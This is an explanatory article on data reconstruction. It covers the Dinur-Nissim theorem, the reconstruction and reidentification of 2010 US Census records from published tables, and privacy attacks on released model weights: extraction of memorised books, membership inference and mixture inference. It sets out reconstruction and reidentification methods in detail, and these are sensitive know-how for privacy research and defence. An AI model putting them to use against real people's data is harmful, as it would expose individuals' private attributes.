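# Can released model weights be turned back into training records? What the Dinur-Nissim theorem and the census reconstruction predict

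## The question and the terms it needs

Database reconstruction means recovering individual records from published statistics computed from them. The subject dates from 2003, when the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too many accurate statistics about a database reveal its records. Since then, it has become common for laboratories to train artificial intelligence models on records, such as photographs or web pages, and release the models' weights (also called parameters). These are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine a model's output for each input. A statistical agency's tables and a model's weights are both numbers computed from records. Researchers have turned a country's tables back into records. It is disputed whether anyone can do the same with weights, and whether the 2003 theorem gives a reason to expect it.

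In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the published sets of tables from the 2010 US Census and worked out which records would produce them. This can be done by hand for one census block in Yankton, South Dakota, which had a single resident. One table lists that person as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and another as not Hispanic. Together they give a record that appears in none of the tables. For larger blocks, the researchers used software that solves systems of equations, and it determined the records of 97 million people, with most adult ages in bands. Because of this reconstruction, the Census Bureau protected the 2020 Census with random noise.

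In 2010 the bureau released microdata, files with one row per person, only as a 10 percent sample and only for areas of at least 100,000 people. But it published tables for single blocks, because it assumed that combining people into counts hid them. Developers of machine learning models often rely on a similar assumption. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks, that model owners tend to release the model and withhold the data, assuming that the data will not leak.

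In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) groups attacks on statistics and on neural networks as data reconstruction, which it credits Dinur and Nissim with introducing. But their result was about linear statistics, such as counts, and the shared name does not show that it also applies to model weights.

### How training turns records into weights

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on an input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training usually starts from random weights, and it needs a loss: a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the records call for. For an image classifier the loss is high when the model puts the wrong label on a photograph. For a language model it is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes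 next in a document. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope and then repeats the calculation, normally on a small batch of records at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t)$$

Here $L_B$ is the average loss over batch $B$, and $\eta$ is the step size.

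A one-weight model that predicts $w \cdot x$ is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it is trained on two records, one with input 1 and output 2, and the other with input 2 and output 3. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over both records, its gradient is $5w - 8$. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.4, and settles at 1.6. Both records affect this final value, but they can't be recovered from it alone, because the same inputs with outputs of 0 and 4 would also give 1.6.

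Real training runs differ mainly in scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models for a privacy study, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In the experiments that followed usual practice, they trained each model on a single pass through its data, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight.

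Producing a table of counts from records is much simpler than training a model. The agency scores each record 1 if it fits a description and 0 if it does not, then adds up the scores. A linear query is a question whose answer is a weighted sum over the records, and Abowd and colleagues could write every statistic in their 34 tables in that form. Each person adds the same amount to a count regardless of who else is in the file. In training, how a record changes the weights depends on their values when that record is processed, and so on the random starting values and all the records before it. Weights also lack titles like those on census cells, which identify the people counted.

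Released weights and published tables are both computed from a dataset. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) writes the weights as $\theta = A(D)$, where $A$ is the training algorithm and $D$ is the dataset the developer runs it on. Tabulation fits the same formula. Either one is an exact release if the publisher adds no random noise to protect privacy.

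### Five meanings of inversion

"Inverting a model's weights" can mean any of five things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most ambitious goal is to recover all or most of the dataset, which is what "reconstruction" means when it stands alone. Wen and colleagues use the word this way, though they add that the field has no agreed formal definition and that papers measure success differently. For example, in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of a simple network to tell frogs from trucks in 100 small photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the dataset holds 307,200. When the model had ten times that many parameters, about three million, they rebuilt all 100 photographs from the trained weights. That is about 30,000 parameters per photograph, whereas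 the language models of Hayes and colleagues had twenty tokens for every parameter.

A narrower task is to recover one record when the attacker, whom Balle and colleagues call an informed adversary, already has all the others. The one-weight model shows why the extra knowledge helps so much. Suppose the attacker has the weight, 1.6, the whole first record and the second record's input. At the minimum of the loss, $1.6 \times (1 + 4) = 2 + 2y$, so the missing output $y$ is 3. For linear and logistic regression, Balle and colleagues proved that an informed adversary can recover the entire missing record exactly. For neural networks, they trained a second network that takes a model's weights as input and returns a picture, and used it to recover recognisable training images from a classifier with 55,000 parameters. They concede that the adversary is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence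 that stops it will also stop weaker attackers. The result is strong evidence that a single image can leave a readable trace in the weights, but an attacker without the other records has a far larger problem to solve.

Extraction means getting a model to generate particular passages from its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back a nearly perfect copy of the book. They distinguish extraction from memorisation, which covers any training data that could be reconstructed from the model by any means, so a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent. The legal analysis *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that extraction needs no separate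 system to reconstruct the content. The model under study generates the text itself, so nobody has to solve for the records as the census team did. But the usual test starts from a copy of the book, which supplies both the prompt and the text to check the output against.

Membership inference has a much narrower goal than reconstruction, which is to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The theory literature calls it tracing, and NIST dates it to work on genomic statistics, where mere presence in a medical study can be sensitive. Hayes and colleagues ran one of the strongest known membership inference attacks on their language models. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing would score 0.5, and under ordinary training conditions the attack scored above that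 but below 0.7. An accurate reconstruction would also settle membership. Reconstructing the training data from membership tests is much harder, because it would require a list of candidates that includes every training record and a test that never errs. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect its membership.

Finally, an investigator may want only the recipe, the proportions in which a developer mixed different kinds of data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from two sets of weights, those of a base model and those of the same model after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The method blends the two sets in varying proportions to imitate the stages of training, and measures how strongly samples from each category would have pushed the weights in the direction they moved.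 Its estimates of each category's share were off by 0.046 on average for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, against 0.154 for a guess of equal shares. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses only generated text. Its estimates overlapped the true mixture by about 95 percent for a Llama model with six broad categories, but by only 30 percent for a coding model with 87 programming languages. Both methods need the list of categories in advance. A recipe contains no training records, and Balle and colleagues remark that attacks on such overall properties do not in general compromise individuals.

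Recovering a prompt from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the prompt, is a different problem with a confusingly similar name. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost every setting of the weights, different prompts give different activations. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from a small GPT-2 model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) takes up the same task. In both papers, the weights are known and fixed, and the unknown is what a user typed. The 2025 theorem compares two prompts in one model, so it leaves open whether different training sets can produce the same weights. Nikolaou and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss the Hamburg data protection commissioner's argument that a model's weights are not personal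 data. They note that the argument concerned training data and did not address activations.

### Differential privacy

The usual formal standard for protecting records, in tables and in models alike, is differential privacy. It is a property of the procedure that produces a release. A randomised procedure $M$ has it, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in the presence of one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

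$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, up to a small allowance $\delta$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and someone who sees the output learns very little about whether the record was included. Publishers often use much larger values. NIST gives 19.61 for the 2020 Census, which makes the factor roughly 330 million. However, Balle and colleagues found that values of $\varepsilon$ too large to hide whether a record was included can still prevent its reconstruction.

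A procedure with no randomness cannot meet the condition unless it ignores the data. If $D$ and $D'$ lead to different outputs, let $S$ contain only the output for $D$, and the inequality becomes $1 \le \delta$, which is false for any $\delta < 1$. Exact tables of counts therefore fail. Training from a fixed starting point with a fixed order of batches also fails, because an informed adversary with two candidates for the missing record can train a model on each and see which one matches the release. Ordinary training is random, but developers do not choose that randomness to satisfy the inequality. They can add noise that satisfies it, and *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter language model with public weights that was trained this way from start to finish. Even then, the guarantee covers single records and does not hide the recipe. NIST notes that several attempts to use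 differential privacy against the inference of overall properties have failed.

### Three views

There are three views of what an attacker can get from exactly released weights. The first is that exact weights are exact answers about the records, so enough of them determine the training data, much as the census tables determined the records in most blocks. The second is that weights hold too little information for this. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and a training set can be far larger than a model with that capacity could store. The third is that a minority of records leak. Cooper and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely.

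## What the Dinur-Nissim theorem proves

The view that exact weights determine the training data borrows its reasoning from a theorem about counts. In the model that Dinur and Nissim studied in 2003, a database is a list of $n$ secret bits $d_1, \dots, d_n$, one per person. A bit might be 1 if the person has the sickle cell trait and 0 if not. A query names a subset $S$ of the people, and its true answer is the number of ones in that subset. The curator, meaning whoever holds the data, replies with a number $a_S$ that may be wrong by up to $E$:

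$$\Big|\,a_S - \sum_{i \in S} d_i\,\Big| \le E$$

The attacker sees the answers, knows which subset each one refers to, and tries to work out the bits.

Published tables group people by characteristics rather than by name. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits each record into a secret bit and identifying details, such as age and address, that the attacker already has. A query selects people by these details ("how many women over 40 have the trait?"), so it can't separate people whose details are identical. If no two people share the same details, then for any subset, some combination of conditions selects exactly those people.

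When the answers are exact, so that $E = 0$, reconstruction can be simple algebra. For example, an attacker might learn that three bits satisfy $d_1 + d_2 = 1$, $d_2 + d_3 = 2$ and $d_1 + d_3 = 1$. Two bits sum to 2 only if both are 1, so $d_2 = d_3 = 1$, and then $d_1 = 0$. The attacker does not need the third sum, because each bit can only be 0 or 1. If the unknowns could be any numbers, the first two sums would also allow other solutions, such as $d_1 = 0.5$, $d_2 = 0.5$ and $d_3 = 1.5$.

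Exact counts can expose one person even when each covers a large group. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of two counts from a medical database: the people with the sickle cell trait, and the people with the trait who are not named X. The difference is 1 if Mr X has the trait and 0 if he doesn't. A little noise stops this attack. If each count may be off by 1, the difference may be off by 2, which is enough to hide whether he has the trait. Dinur and Nissim showed that small noise fails to protect privacy once the curator answers enough queries, no matter how the curator chooses the noise.

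### When the curator answers every subset

Suppose the curator publishes a count for each of the $2^n$ possible subsets, each within $E$ of the true count. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all $2^n$ possible lists of bits and keep any list whose count for every subset is within $E$ of the published count. At least one list qualifies, because the true one does. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such list is wrong about at most $4E$ people.

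Suppose $n$ is 10,000, $E$ is 100, and a candidate list has 500 wrong bits. At least 250 of the mistakes must go in the same direction. Suppose the candidate has zeros for 250 people whose true bits are ones. For the subset made up of exactly those people, the true count is 250, so the published answer is at least 150. The candidate's count is 0, which would fit only if the answer were 100 or less, so the attacker can rule the candidate out. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which subset will rule out a bad candidate, because the curator has answered them all. In general, a candidate with more than $4E$ mistakes has more than $2E$ in one direction, and two counts that are more than $2E$ apart can't both be within $E$ of the same answer.

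Even if every answer is off by 5 percent of $n$, the attacker recovers at least 80 percent of the bits, whereas guessing gets about half. The textbook chapter *What is Aggregate?* (2021) concludes that the curator can keep every attacker below 60 percent accuracy only by getting at least one answer wrong by 10 percent of $n$ or more, which makes that answer useless for most purposes.

The theorem assumes nothing about the bits, so the attacker can't be relying on correlations, as Dwork, Smith and colleagues point out in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (2017). Someone who learns from a medical study that smoking causes cancer can infer something about any smoker, including those who took no part in it. The survey does not count this inference as an attack. A reconstruction, by contrast, yields facts about the particular people in the database.

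### Random subsets and linear programming

For 10,000 people, $2^n$ has more than 3,000 digits, so no curator could publish all those answers. Dinur and Nissim's other result needs far fewer. The attacker makes on the order of $n \log^2 n$ queries, each about a random subset that includes each person with probability one half. If every error is well below $\sqrt{n}$, the attacker recovers all but a vanishing share of the bits, which later papers call blatant non-privacy. The computing time grows only as a power of $n$.

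With 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100 and $n \log^2 n$ is about 1.8 million, using base-2 logarithms. Later proofs removed the logarithms. *What is Aggregate?* uses $20n$ random queries, or 200,000 here. The lecture notes *Course Overview / Privacy Challenges* (Wang and Qiao, 2021) prove that $n$ random queries are enough to recover 90 percent of the bits if the errors stay below a small constant times $\sqrt{n}$.

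The proof again shows that every candidate with many mistakes contradicts the answer to at least one query, but now the queries are chosen at random. Suppose a candidate is wrong about $m$ people. A random subset contains about half of them, and each one shifts the candidate's count by 1 relative to the true count, up or down. These shifts partly cancel, but like heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses, they rarely cancel completely. Across random subsets, the gap between the two counts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}/2$, which is 25 for a candidate with 2,500 mistakes. A candidate can fit the answer to a query only if its gap is at most $2E$, so if $\sqrt{m}/2$ is well above $2E$, each random query has a fair chance of ruling the candidate out.

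*What is Aggregate?* puts figures on this. If $m$ is at least $256E^2$, each query rules the candidate out with a probability of at least one in ten. The probability that the candidate survives all $20n$ queries is then at most $0.9^{20n}$, which is less than $2^{-2n}$. There are only $2^n$ candidates, so the probability that any candidate this bad survives is at most

$$2^n \cdot 2^{-2n} = 2^{-n}$$

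For 10,000 people and errors of at most 1, the attacker is almost certain to get fewer than 256 bits wrong. For errors of up to 5, the bound of $256E^2$ rises to 6,400 wrong bits, which is worse than guessing. According to the chapter, a more careful analysis would improve its constants a good deal. But even then, $\sqrt{n}$ describes how the tolerable error grows with the size of the database, so an attacker can't assume that an error of 90 is small enough because $\sqrt{n}$ is 100.

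So far the attacker has to check $2^n$ candidates. Linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, avoids this and runs in polynomial time. The attacker lets each unknown take any value from 0 to 1, uses a solver to find values whose sums are all within $E$ of the published answers, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. If the solver returns 0.93, 0.08 and 0.71 for three people, the attacker guesses 1, 0, 1. The proof is harder because there are infinitely many fractional candidates, but it reaches much the same conclusion, that the number of wrong bits is at most a constant times $E^2$.

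### Why the limit is √n

A simple defence shows that no attacker can do much better with this many queries. The curator draws a random fifth of the records, answers every query from those records alone, and multiplies the result by five. The answers contain nothing about the people outside the sample, so the attacker can only guess their bits, and gets about 40 percent of all the bits wrong. Yet the answers are fairly accurate, with a largest error on the order of $\sqrt{n \log k}$ for $k$ queries. If half of the 10,000 bits are ones and each query covers a random half of the people, the errors have a standard deviation of about 97, and the worst of 200,000 answers is off by roughly 450. Errors only a few times larger than $\sqrt{n}$ can therefore defeat every attack that uses $20n$ queries, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

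The same defence explains why an attacker who faces errors of 5 percent needs exponentially many queries. The sampling error $\sqrt{n \log k}$ reaches a fixed fraction of $n$ only when $\log k$ is itself proportional to $n$. For the cases in between, Dwork and colleagues state in their survey that with $m$ random queries, where $m$ is anywhere from $1.1n$ to $2^n$, an attacker can tolerate errors up to a constant times

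$$\sqrt{n \log (m/n)}$$

The formula is of order $\sqrt{n}$ when $m$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, and of order $n$ when $m$ is $2^n$. The general attack behind it takes exponential time because it searches through all the candidates. An attacker limited to polynomial time can use linear programming, which works when the errors are below the order of $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who can get only a fixed multiple of $n$ answers faces nearly the same limit, even with more computing power.

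Sampling error in a count is also on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. If the 10,000 people are a random sample from a larger population, sampling error already shifts a count by something like 100 people, or one percentage point. Noise well below that level adds almost nothing to a researcher's total error. The theorem implies that noise this small can't protect a database through a long series of queries.

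However, preventing reconstruction is a low standard. The sampling defence meets it, even though its answers can reveal everything about the fifth of the people in the sample. Cohen and colleagues add that membership inference can succeed even when errors are well above $\sqrt{n}$.

### Which queries allow reconstruction

The subsets don't have to be random, but not every set of queries will do. Suppose a curator publishes, for every age, the number of people up to that age who have the trait, and no two people are the same age. In order of age, the bits could be 0, 1, 0, 1, … or 1, 0, 1, 0, …. These lists differ for every person, but their running totals never differ by more than 1. The attacker can recover every bit from exact totals by subtracting each from the next, but if the totals may be off by 1, the attacker can't tell which of the two lists is true. The attack therefore fails even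 though there are as many answers as people and the error is far below $\sqrt{n}$.

The survey by Dwork and colleagues gives a general condition. Write the queries as the rows of a matrix $B$ of zeros and ones. The difference between two lists of bits is a vector $z$ of entries $-1$, 0 and 1, and $Bz$ holds the gaps between their answers. The partial discrepancy is the smallest value that the largest gap can take when the lists differ in at least a share $\beta$ of the places:

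$$\mathrm{disc}_\beta(B) = \min_{z}\ \max_j\, |(Bz)_j|$$

If the partial discrepancy is more than $2E$, every candidate with that many mistakes contradicts at least one answer, and an attacker with enough time succeeds. If it is less than $2E$, two very different lists fit the same answers, and no attacker can reliably choose between them. For the running totals, the partial discrepancy is at most 1 even when $\beta$ is 100 percent.

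Cohen and colleagues list threshold counts like these, along with histograms, among the queries a curator can answer under differential privacy with errors far below $\sqrt{n}$. But reconstruction is possible from enough ordinary cross-tabulations, which count people who have several attributes at once, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday.

### Wild answers and fewer queries

The 2003 theorem requires every answer to be accurate. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that an attacker can still reconstruct the data when some answers are badly wrong. The queries are sums with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. The attacker again uses linear programming, this time to find the list whose answers have the smallest total absolute difference from the published ones. With a number of queries proportional to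 $n$, the attacker recovers nearly all the bits as long as fewer than about 23.9 percent of the answers are arbitrarily wrong and the errors in the rest are well below $\sqrt{n}$.

This threshold arises because the gaps between any wrong candidate's answers and the true ones follow a bell curve. To make the candidate look better than the truth, the curator must tamper with answers whose gaps add up to more than half of the total. Choosing the answers with the largest gaps requires the fewest changes. In a bell curve, the largest 23.9 percent of the absolute values make up half of the total. A curator who tampers with more than that share of the answers can make the attacker's program return any list they choose.

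An attacker with unlimited time needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. Exactly half is not enough, because a curator could answer half of the queries from the real list and half from a copy with every bit flipped, and the attacker could not tell which list was real (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008, *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*). Even so, Dwork and colleagues prove in the 2007 paper that an attacker can narrow the possibilities to a short list. If only a tenth of the answers are accurate, one attack leaves at most ten candidates, one of which is close to the real list when $n$ is large enough.

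Dwork and Yekhanin also made the attack faster by replacing the random subsets with $n$ fixed ones. For four people, the queries are the total, $d_1 + d_2$, $d_1 + d_3$ and $d_1 + d_4$. Adding the three pair sums and subtracting the total leaves $2d_1$, and the other bits follow from the pair sums. The same pattern works whenever $n$ is a power of two, and the attacker can pad other databases to such a size. The attacker recovers the bits with a fast Fourier transform, which quickly computes all the necessary sums and differences together. This takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, compared with a worst case of $n^5 \log^4 n$ for the 2003 attack.

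Noise in the answers has a limited effect on the recovered bits, because each bit is computed from all the answers. The squared errors in the recovered values, summed over all $n$ people, total at most a fixed multiple of $E^2$, however large $n$ is. A bit comes out wrong only if its value is off by at least a half, so not many bits can be wrong. In the survey's version of the attack, which uses about $2n$ counts, at most $16E^2$ bits are wrong. For 10,000 people and errors of up to 7, at least 92 percent of the bits are right.

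With these attacks, the attacker learns nothing until the number of queries is on the order of $n$ and then learns almost everything. Dwork and Yekhanin's other attack recovers one bit at a time, and the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on $n$. It works even when nearly half of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, but the errors in the rest must be much smaller than the largest weight in a query. If 40 percent of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, for example, the attacker needs weights of up to about 2,000 and errors no larger than 13 in the other answers. One run recovers the bit correctly with probability at least 3/4, and repeating the attack makes mistakes rare.

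### The slogan and the premises

Dwork and Roth call the general lesson the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which Cohen and colleagues word as "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Dwork and Roth note that the law applies to every technique for protecting data, including differential privacy. It also covers curators who publish a single file instead of answering queries. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar report that research statisticians often ask for a "noisy table" so that they can later compute accurate answers to questions nobody has thought of yet. An attacker could use the same table to compute the answers to random subset queries, so a table that is accurate enough for every purpose also allows reconstruction.

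The slogan leaves out the quantities and the kind of question. How accurate is too accurate depends on the number of queries, and both depend on $n$. The running totals by age show that the kind of question can also determine whether privacy is lost. The slogan doesn't define loss of privacy either. In Dinur and Nissim's model the definition is obvious, because the attacker either gets nearly all the bits or doesn't. For data in general, Moran, Nissim and Tsfadia (2025) conclude in *Data Reconstruction* that a single definition of a reconstruction attack may not exist.

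The theorem can be applied to other releases, such as census tables or the coefficients of a logistic regression, which the survey by Dwork and colleagues also treats as linear statistics. But any application has to meet four premises:

1. There are many answers per unknown. The efficient attacks need at least about one answer for every unknown bit, and a record with a hundred unknown bits needs about a hundred times as many answers as a record with one.
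2. The attacker knows the queries, which means knowing which records went into each published number and with what weights. In the basic model the attacker has everyone's identifying details. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar observe that an attacker without them can label the records with hash values, which are codes computed from the details, and match the codes to people later.
3. The errors are small. Each published number has to be close to the true answer to a linear query, with an error well below $\sqrt{n}$ if the number of queries is proportional to $n$. Printing a number to many decimal places does not meet this premise unless the number is close to a weighted sum over the records.
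4. Each unknown comes from a small set of values that the attacker knows. With bits, rounding removes every error smaller than a half. Cohen and colleagues extend the attacks to whole numbers and real numbers, but there the attacker gets only to within 1 of the true value for most people. This is close enough for an age in years, but it gives no information about a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of a pixel on that scale.

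## How census records were reconstructed from published tables

The 2010 US Census comes close to meeting all four premises. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308,745,538 people. Its documentation explains whom each number counts, the counts contain no added noise, and the answers behind them come from short lists, such as two sexes and about a hundred ages. But the bureau designed its tables for people who plan schools and draw voting districts, so the groups they count are far from random subsets of the population. The theorem alone could not predict how much an attacker would recover from them. Abowd and colleagues, all bureau employees or contractors at the time, tried the attack on the whole country.

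The bureau computed exact counts for every table, but from a file it had altered. Before tabulating, it drew a sample of households, paired each one with a similar household nearby (one with the same number of adults and children, for example), and exchanged the two households' locations. A swap leaves the number of people on a block unchanged but can change the ages or races recorded there. The bureau calls the swapped file the Hundred-Percent Detail File. An attacker who works backwards from the tables can recover only this file, in which some records place people where they did not live.

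### From tables to equations

The researchers used 34 sets of tables from the bureau's main release. Eighteen give counts of people for each census block, the smallest area in the census, and 16 give counts for each census tract, which consists of many blocks. The researchers left out 159 other block-level tables and 68 other tract-level tables.

The 34 sets cover five facts about each person: block, sex, age, race, and whether the person is Hispanic. The race question has six categories and people may choose more than one, which makes 63 possible answers. The tract tables list age in single years up to 99, while most block tables group ages into bands. One block table lists single years up to 20, and combining it with the others gives 38 age groups: single years from 0 to 21, then bands such as 22 to 24 and 25 to 29.

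On any one block, there are therefore 2 × 38 × 63 × 2 = 9,576 possible kinds of person. The attacker wants to know how many people of each kind live there, and every published count is a sum of some of these unknown numbers:

$$A x = c, \qquad x_i \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$$

Here $x$ lists the 9,576 unknowns and $c$ lists the published counts. Each row of $A$ corresponds to one count, with a 1 for every kind of person the count includes and a 0 for the rest. For example, the published number of Black women aged 30 to 34 is the sum of two unknowns, one for Hispanic women and one for non-Hispanic women.

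Many of the counts are redundant because totals can be computed from their parts. Without the redundant counts, the tables contain 5.0 billion statistics for inhabited areas, or about 16 per person. Each person's record is one of 9,576 kinds, which takes about 13 bits to specify, so there is slightly more than one statistic per unknown bit. Efficient attacks on random subsets need roughly that many, though the comparison is loose because the census tables are not random.

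A single block still has only about 780 independent counts of its own for the 9,576 unknowns, too few to solve for them with ordinary algebra. The attacker can get further because the unknowns are numbers of people, so they can't be negative or fractional. If a table shows no Hispanic residents, every unknown for a Hispanic person must be zero, which eliminates half of the unknowns. The average populated block has about 50 residents, so many of its published counts are zeros, and each zero eliminates every kind of person it covers.

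Abowd and colleagues reconstructed the records using integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations. Their program has one variable for each record that might exist, equal to 1 if the record is in the file and 0 if it isn't. If a table shows 50 women aged 22 to 24 on a block, there can be at most 50 Asian Hispanic women aged 22, so the program has 50 variables for them. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches for values that reproduce every table. The researchers gave it nothing to maximise and accepted the first solution it found, without using any statistical knowledge about which solutions are more plausible.

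The researchers ran two versions of the attack. One solves each block separately from the block tables. The other also uses the tract tables, so it solves all the blocks in a tract together. For instance, the number of white non-Hispanic men aged 32 in the tract has to equal the sum over its blocks. Integer programs can take impractically long to solve in the worst case, but the researchers report that Gurobi solved these very quickly at its default settings.

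### A block of 16 people

One census block in Jefferson County, Alabama, is small enough to reconstruct by hand. The table below combines the published counts by sex and age with the separate counts for white residents.

| Sex | Age | People | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Male | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Male | 30–34 | 1 | 0 |
| Male | 45–49 | 1 | 0 |
| Male | 55–59 | 1 | 0 |
| Male | 67–69 | 1 | 1 |
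| Female | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Female | 30–34 | 1 | 0 |
| Female | 35–39 | 1 | 0 |
| Female | 45–49 | 1 | 0 |
| Female | 55–59 | 3 | 1 |
| Female | 70–74 | 2 | 2 |
| Female | 75–79 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker could start with the "People" column, which gives 16 records with a sex and an age group but no race. Another table shows that none of the 16 is Hispanic, and the race table shows four white residents and twelve Black residents. At this point 860 different files would still fit, because the four white residents could be almost any of the 16 (people of the same sex and age group count as interchangeable here). The counts of white residents by sex and age rule out all but one of these files. They show one white man aged 67 to 69, one white woman aged 55 to 59 and two white women aged 70 to 74. Everyone else must be Black, which is consistent with a similar table for Black residents.

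For the man aged 30 to 34, the solver also returned an exact age, 32. That age fits the tract tables, but other ages might fit them equally well. Above age 21, only the age group is certain.

### How the attacker can check the result

When several files fit the tables, the solver returns one of them, and the attacker can't tell from that file alone how much of it is right. Suppose a block has two residents, and the tables show only that one is a man, one is a woman, one is white and one is Black. The residents could be a white man and a Black woman, or a Black man and a white woman. If the solver returns the wrong pair, both records are false.

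Abowd and colleagues therefore ran a second integer program, which searches for the file that fits the same tables but differs as much as possible from the first. The result is a measure they call solution variability:

$$\text{solvar} = 100 \times \max_{h'} \frac{\sum_i |h_i - h'_i|}{2N}$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of people of kind $i$ in the first file, $h'_i$ is the number in another file that fits the published tables, and $N$ is the population of the block. Changing one record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so dividing the sum by $2N$ gives the share of records that differ. In the two-person example, four counts each differ by 1, so the solution variability is 100 percent, while in the Alabama block it is zero.

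The true file always fits the tables, because the bureau computed the tables from it. If only one file fits, it must be the true one. An attacker can find the blocks where only one file fits using just the published tables and a solver, and then knows that those reconstructions are correct. Nobody has a comparable way to prove that training data reconstructed from a neural network is correct.

Solution variability is zero in 70 percent of populated blocks. These blocks are mostly small, averaging 22 people against 114 in the others, so they hold only 97 million residents, or 31 percent of the population. For the country as a whole, at most 20.1 percent of records can differ between any two files that fit. A record counts as different if even one of its facts changes, but only race and Hispanic origin can change in this comparison, because the tables fix the number of males and females in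 each age group on each block. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers made the calculation feasible for six million blocks by replacing the tract equations with weaker inequalities, which allow some files that do not fit.

The bound describes the worst case, and the solver's arbitrary choices were more accurate than that. When the researchers compared their reconstruction with the confidential swapped file, at least 95 percent of the reconstructed records were accurate on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin.

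An attacker can make the reconstruction more certain by adding tables. An earlier version of the attack used 32 of the 34 sets and fully determined the records of 82.9 million people. Adding the other two, which cover race, raised the number by 14.3 million, to about 97 million. An extra exact table can only rule out possible files, so it never makes the solution less certain. The release included many tables that the researchers did not use, so 97 million is a minimum for the full release.

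However, the certificate covers only the swapped file, so an attacker can be sure that a record is in that file, but not that the household lived on that block.

### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records have no names. Adding names is a separate step, called re-identification, and requires a second file that lists people by name. The attacker looks in that file for a person whose block, sex and age match a reconstructed record, then copies the record's race and Hispanic origin to that person.

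Abowd and colleagues tried this with two name files. The first combined data that four companies had sold to the bureau between 2009 and 2011. It had about 289 million entries with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, but only 106 million matched a census response on the person's identity, block, sex and age group. The second file simulated an attacker with much better information, using the census responses of 276 million people with race and Hispanic origin removed. The researchers replaced names with identification codes in both files.

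They then checked each match against the original responses, from before the swapping. They confirmed a match if the person, block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin were all correct. The attack's accuracy is the share of matches they confirmed. A real attacker would not have the census responses and would have to check a sample another way, perhaps by visiting addresses.

High accuracy alone would prove little, because on a block where 48 of 50 residents are white and non-Hispanic, guessing that combination for everyone is 96 percent accurate without any reconstruction. The researchers therefore compared the attack with two simple guessing methods that use only the block's totals. One is to always guess the most common combination of race and Hispanic origin on the block, and the other is to guess each combination as often as it occurs there.

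They also asked what an attacker could have inferred about a person who had never answered the census. If the 68-year-old white man on the Alabama block had not responded, the tables would show no man aged 67 to 69, and the best guess would be that he was Black, like most of his neighbours. Because he did respond, an attacker who knows his address, sex and age can look up his race. Abowd and colleagues count this kind of inference as a breach of confidentiality.

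The people most exposed to the attack are the only ones of their sex and age group on their block and differ from the block's most common race and Hispanic origin. The fully determined blocks contain 3.4 million such people, about 1 percent of the US population, and the attack inferred their race and Hispanic origin with 95 percent accuracy. Guessing the block's most common race and Hispanic origin would be wrong for all of them. Some of the attack's remaining errors come from swapping, the main reason a perfectly reconstructed record can still be wrong about a resident. An attacker with the confidential file itself could have achieved essentially the same accuracy, so aggregating the records into tables had added almost no protection.

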